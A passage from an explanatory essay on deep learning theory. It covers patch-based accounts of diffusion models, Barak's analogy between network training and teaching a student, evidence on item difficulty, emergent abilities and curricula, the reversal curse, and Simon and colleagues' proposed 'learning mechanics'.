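Locality cannot be the whole explanation, because Bonnaire and colleagues also used convolutional networks, and these still learned to copy small training sets. The networks were U-Nets, which can combine information from the whole image. The two accounts are compatible if such networks rely on local patches for much of training and learn whole images only later, but neither study tested this.

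Many image generators also use attention, which directly links distant parts of an image. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the patch formula still explained about 77% of the variation in a typical picture, compared with 48% for the formula that only copies. The network often turned the patchwork into a recognisable object, which the theory does not explain. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch argument to models that generate images from discrete tokens. There too, the optimal model reverts to copying when the patch covers the whole image.

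## Is training a network like teaching a student?

A large network can learn general patterns and store individual passages in the same training run, so neither "fitting a curve" nor "memorising" fully describes its training. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares training to teaching a student a skill. The comparison partly holds, but some of the similarities also appear in much simpler statistical methods, and language models differ from students in important ways.

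### Two pictures of learning

In Barak's first picture, a statistician looks for the function that best fits noisy data, perhaps with a penalty for complexity. In the second, a student learns a mathematical skill, such as taking derivatives, by working through exercises. The code for training a network matches the first picture, but Barak argues that the results look more like the second, especially when a network learns representations from unlabelled data.

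| | Fitting a statistical model | Teaching a student |
|---|---|---|
| Result | An estimate of one function | A skill that also helps with related tasks |
| More varied data | Can hurt, because a mixture of two sources is harder to learn than either alone | Helps, or at least does no harm |
| Progress | Steady, with diminishing returns | Concepts "click" and unlock new abilities |
| Choice of loss and data | Small details can matter a lot | Different textbooks lead to similar knowledge |
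| Difficulty | Most examples are about equally hard | Some problems are harder for everyone |

Barak notes that language models learn well whether they predict the next token or fill in hidden ones. The stitching experiments also support him, since supervised and self-supervised networks had largely interchangeable layers. His evidence that engineers act like teachers is weaker. A training log from Meta shows them switching optimisers partway through a run, but people also adjust other unstable numerical procedures by hand.

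Experts have drawn wrong conclusions from the statistical picture before. In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued from the bias-variance trade-off that general-purpose networks would fail at difficult perception tasks unless people built in the important properties by hand.

Barak calls the student comparison "hardly perfect". He suggests that different parts of a network learn different things at different times, including representations, predictions, implicit regularisation and pure noise.

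### Are some examples harder for everyone?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. For example, they took 949 models trained on CIFAR-10 and also tested them on CINIC-10 pictures, which have the same ten classes but come from ImageNet. After they rescaled both accuracies, a straight line relating the two explained 99.1% of the variation. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

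Barak thinks the best explanation is that models differ in skill and examples in difficulty. A simple version shows why this would produce a line. Suppose a model with skill $\theta$ gets an example of difficulty $\beta$ right with probability $\Phi(\theta-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the model's accuracy on the whole set is

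$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta-\mu}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right).$$

The rescaling that Miller and colleagues used undoes $\Phi$, so both rescaled accuracies are linear functions of $\theta$, and plotting one against the other gives a straight line. If $s=1$ in both sets and the second is harder by 0.5, a model that scores 90% on the first scores 82% on the second, and a model that scores 60% on the first scores 46% on the second.

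But Miller and colleagues found that logistic regression, nearest-neighbour methods and kernel machines followed the same line, so it is not evidence that deep learning in particular resembles teaching. The pattern also had exceptions. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

The skill-and-difficulty model also implies that a better model should do at least as well on every example. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), which Barak co-wrote, tested this by following individual images as networks improved. Some images were easy even for weak networks, some were hard for all of them, and on others accuracy rose in step with the overall average. But better networks did worse on a fourth group. For example, only the stronger networks detected a football in one picture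 labelled "Dalmatian", and they then gave the wrong answer. Ambiguous or wrong labels explained some of these cases but not all.

Kaplun and colleagues collected 1,000 images from CINIC-10 on which networks do worse as their overall accuracy improves. When accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 20 points, accuracy on these images fell by nearly 20. The images are not typical, because the researchers chose them for this property, but they show that a single scale of difficulty is only an approximation. Pretrained networks had far fewer such images than networks with the same overall accuracy trained from random weights.

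### Do models and people find the same things hard?

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with students on medical licensing questions, an English reading test and the SAT, a US college admission test. It used the Rasch model, which educational testers use, to estimate how hard each question was for 21 language models, including GPT-5. The Rasch model resembles the model above but has a logistic curve in place of $\Phi$. The rank correlation between difficulty for the language models and difficulty for students was only 0.13 for the medical questions and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. More than 90% of the language models solved 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students.

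These correlations probably understate the agreement. For three quarters of the medical questions, nearly every model answered correctly, which gives little information about how hard those questions are. Models that saw the right answer and guessed how hard students would find each question did no better on average, with a correlation of 0.28. GPT-5 was more accurate on the tests than GPT-4.1 but worse at guessing difficulty, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.44.

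Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, avoided most of the ceiling problem by using published results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. Their difficulty ratings also predicted which questions were harder for newer models outside that group. But the ratings mostly had little relation to human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. The number of steps correlated with the ratings at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. These human measures are only rough substitutes for students' results. *BRIDGE* (2026) finds a closer connection between difficulty for models and for people, using models' results to predict how long people need for a task.

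How difficult a question is for a model also depends on its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of only about 0.48 between the difficulties of the same mathematics questions in different languages.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests, and that more accurate models agreed more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Students share misconceptions too, but models trained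 on similar text may have picked up the same errors from it.

### Sudden gains in ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) recounts a case in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on a benchmark, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. These three results cannot show how abrupt the change was, because the last model was about thirteen times as large as the one before it, even though the jump resembles a student suddenly understanding a concept.

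Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps in language models' abilities come from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right independently with probability $q$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$. As $q$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.6% to 11% and then 60%. The model improves steadily, but a score that counts only perfect answers makes the improvement look sudden.

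Smooth metrics can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model's predictions depend on the question. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, the jumps in performance remain when the metric changes.

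Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found another cause. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned the task and one that had mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a sudden jump when a run lands in the successful group. The two groups were still visible with a continuous score based on the loss.

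Gains can also be abrupt within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined saved versions of Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten runs for each size. In one test, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared between one saved version and the next. The timing varied between runs, but was earlier on average in larger models, and some of the small models never gained the ability.

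At the same time, several attention heads learned to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, which restored most of the ability. This is strong evidence that the attention patterns helped cause the jump, although the saved versions were usually 1,000 steps apart and each main test used a single prompt. Nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of the largest current models, so we don't know how much their abilities depend on luck.

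### Ordered lessons and mixed subjects

Teachers usually start with easy exercises. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) compared image classifiers trained on examples ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or at random. On standard benchmarks, sorting the examples brought little or no benefit. Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

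For language models, there is more evidence about which training examples to use than about what order to present them in. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, it sometimes made a model worse than before. Neither easy nor hard examples alone consistently improved results across all levels. Earlier studies disagreed about whether easy or hard examples work better, partly because they measured difficulty in different ways. The experiment did not test a course that moved through all ten levels, which might still work well.

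Barak's claim that more varied data is better seems right for large-scale pretraining, but it has limits. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies could not answer in the right format. At 10% some could, and above 20% all could. A model three times as large did so reliably at 10%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for space in small models. But a lower percentage also meant fewer questions to train on, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of competition.

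*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives clearer evidence of a trade-off in models that process images and text. When trained on more kinds of pictures with misleading cues, two of these models got better at handling new kinds of misleading cue but worse on ordinary pictures.

### Where the comparison fails

The networks in the random-label experiments learned 50,000 arbitrary labels, which no student could do. Language models also need far more text than people. By a common estimate, a child encounters about 100 million words by age 13, whereas a model with 8 billion parameters may train on 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. The comparison is not entirely fair, because children also learn from sight, touch and conversation. A pretrained model can learn a narrow task from a few hundred examples, so it needs most of its data during pretraining.

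Students and networks both forget, and the difference is partly one of degree. Students forget what they don't practise, but a network trained on a new task can quickly lose the ability to do an old one, because both tasks use the same weights. Recent language models still have this problem. The *Hubble* models forgot passages they had seen only early in training, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can erase general knowledge.

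Networks also rely on superficial cues, such as image backgrounds, textures or rare words. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy can then be high while accuracy for some groups is unacceptably low. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a text classifier scored 87.0% when a misleading cue agreed with the correct label, 75.9% without the cue and 57.4% when the cue pointed to the wrong label. Training designed to ignore such cues narrowed the range to 67.1–72.6%, but lowered accuracy without the cue. Students also use shortcuts, such as guessing from the wording of an exam question, so shortcuts do not clearly separate them from networks. But a network's reliance on such cues makes its accuracy on new data harder to predict. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting it failed where misleading cues were strong.

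A clearer difference is that a language model may learn a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could give the title when prompted with the composer's name, but not the name when prompted with the title. The training loss for that sentence rewards predicting the title after the name, but not the reverse. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) reported the same weakness in a fine-tuned Gemini model, though it could reverse facts given in its prompt.

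The comparison with students is hard to refute because Barak does not say how networks must resemble students. The evidence would count against it if it implied that the same things are hard for networks and people, or that networks need easy lessons first. Barak claims only that the same examples are hard for different models, which is mostly true, but also true of nearest-neighbour methods.

### A mechanics of learning

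Simon and colleagues compare deep learning to physics instead. During training, gradients move a network's weights through the space of possible settings, much as forces move objects through physical space. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that predicts averages such as the test loss rather than what happens to each weight.

They point to five lines of research that already resemble such a theory:

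- models that theorists can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks
- limits such as infinite width
- simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws
- methods for separating the effects of training settings
- behaviour that very different networks share

One exact result explains something about the two-weight network that predicts $uv$. With infinitely small steps, neighbouring layers of a linear network keep the difference

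$$W_\ell W_\ell^\top-W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$$

constant throughout training. In the two-weight network this difference is $u^2-v^2$ or its negative, so the drift towards flatter solutions described earlier comes entirely from the finite size of the steps.

Research on training settings has produced practical rules. If engineers double both the batch size and the learning rate of stochastic gradient descent and take half as many steps, training follows nearly the same path. For Adam, the learning rate should in theory grow only with the square root of the batch size. Simon and colleagues also cite a study of shared behaviour, in which image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise.

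The programme makes falsifiable claims. Simon and colleagues call the prediction of scaling exponents a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, and Cagnetta and colleagues have passed part of it, for limited data and two text collections. Another claim, the discretisation hypothesis, is that finite networks approximate infinite ones, saving resources but usually performing worse. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute it. This would be hard to show, because critics would have to rule out every possible substitute. Mini-batch noise may help a little, for example, but it would not count because Geiping and colleagues matched its effect with a penalty.

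### Replies to the sceptics

Many researchers doubt that a theory of deep learning will come, since decades of work have not produced one. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep learning is recent, experiments are now quick, and other sciences also took decades. They concede that a full account of language models is far off, but argue that partial theories are already useful. For instance, researchers can use them to choose a large model's learning rate from tests on a small one.

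Critics respond that engineers can find such rules by trial and error or from very simple models, and that most of the theory explains results people already knew. The first point is fair, since the practical benefits are still few. On the second, critics overlook some successes, such as Kamb and Ganguli's formula, which predicted individual generated pictures quite accurately.

Another objection is that people care about a model's abilities and goals, which equations about weights don't describe. Simon and colleagues agree that these need separate study. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the parts of a trained network compute) to biology, and the study of models' behaviour to psychology. Some people expect AI to work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues reply that people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs,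 and that people need to understand AI systems to oversee them. The first reply is a forecast made in April 2026, and progress in AI could quickly prove it wrong. The second would still apply if AI found the theory.

*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and goals, and that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory. Simon and colleagues see work on singular learning theory as having the same goal as their own but using different tools. Singular learning theory would lose much of its appeal if the learning coefficient turned out not to predict which solutions gradient descent finds.

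### A theory of data, or no theory at all

Some researchers think the explanation lies mainly in the data. No method can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Simon and colleagues also report that transformers and convolutional networks classify images about equally well when they have the same computing power, data and training methods. If so, some property of the images may explain why both networks do well.

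But the network's architecture matters as well as the data. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the convolutional ones did far better on new images than the fully connected ones. Simon and colleagues conclude that a theory must describe both the structure of data and how networks learn it. A theory based only on data would predict that different architectures have the same scaling exponents and learn the same representations. Cagnetta and colleagues found an exception on artificial data, where convolutional networks improved faster than the group's theory allowed.

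Barak strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists and thinks that different aspects need different explanations. His view is closer to that of Simon and colleagues than it first appears, because they do not expect their theory to explain everything either. A single theory that correctly predicted the test loss, representations and memorisation of a new kind of network before anyone trained it would be strong evidence against Barak's view. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade. These include predicting scaling exponents, explaining why some optimisers work better than others, and finding out whether deep networks minimise some measure of complexity.
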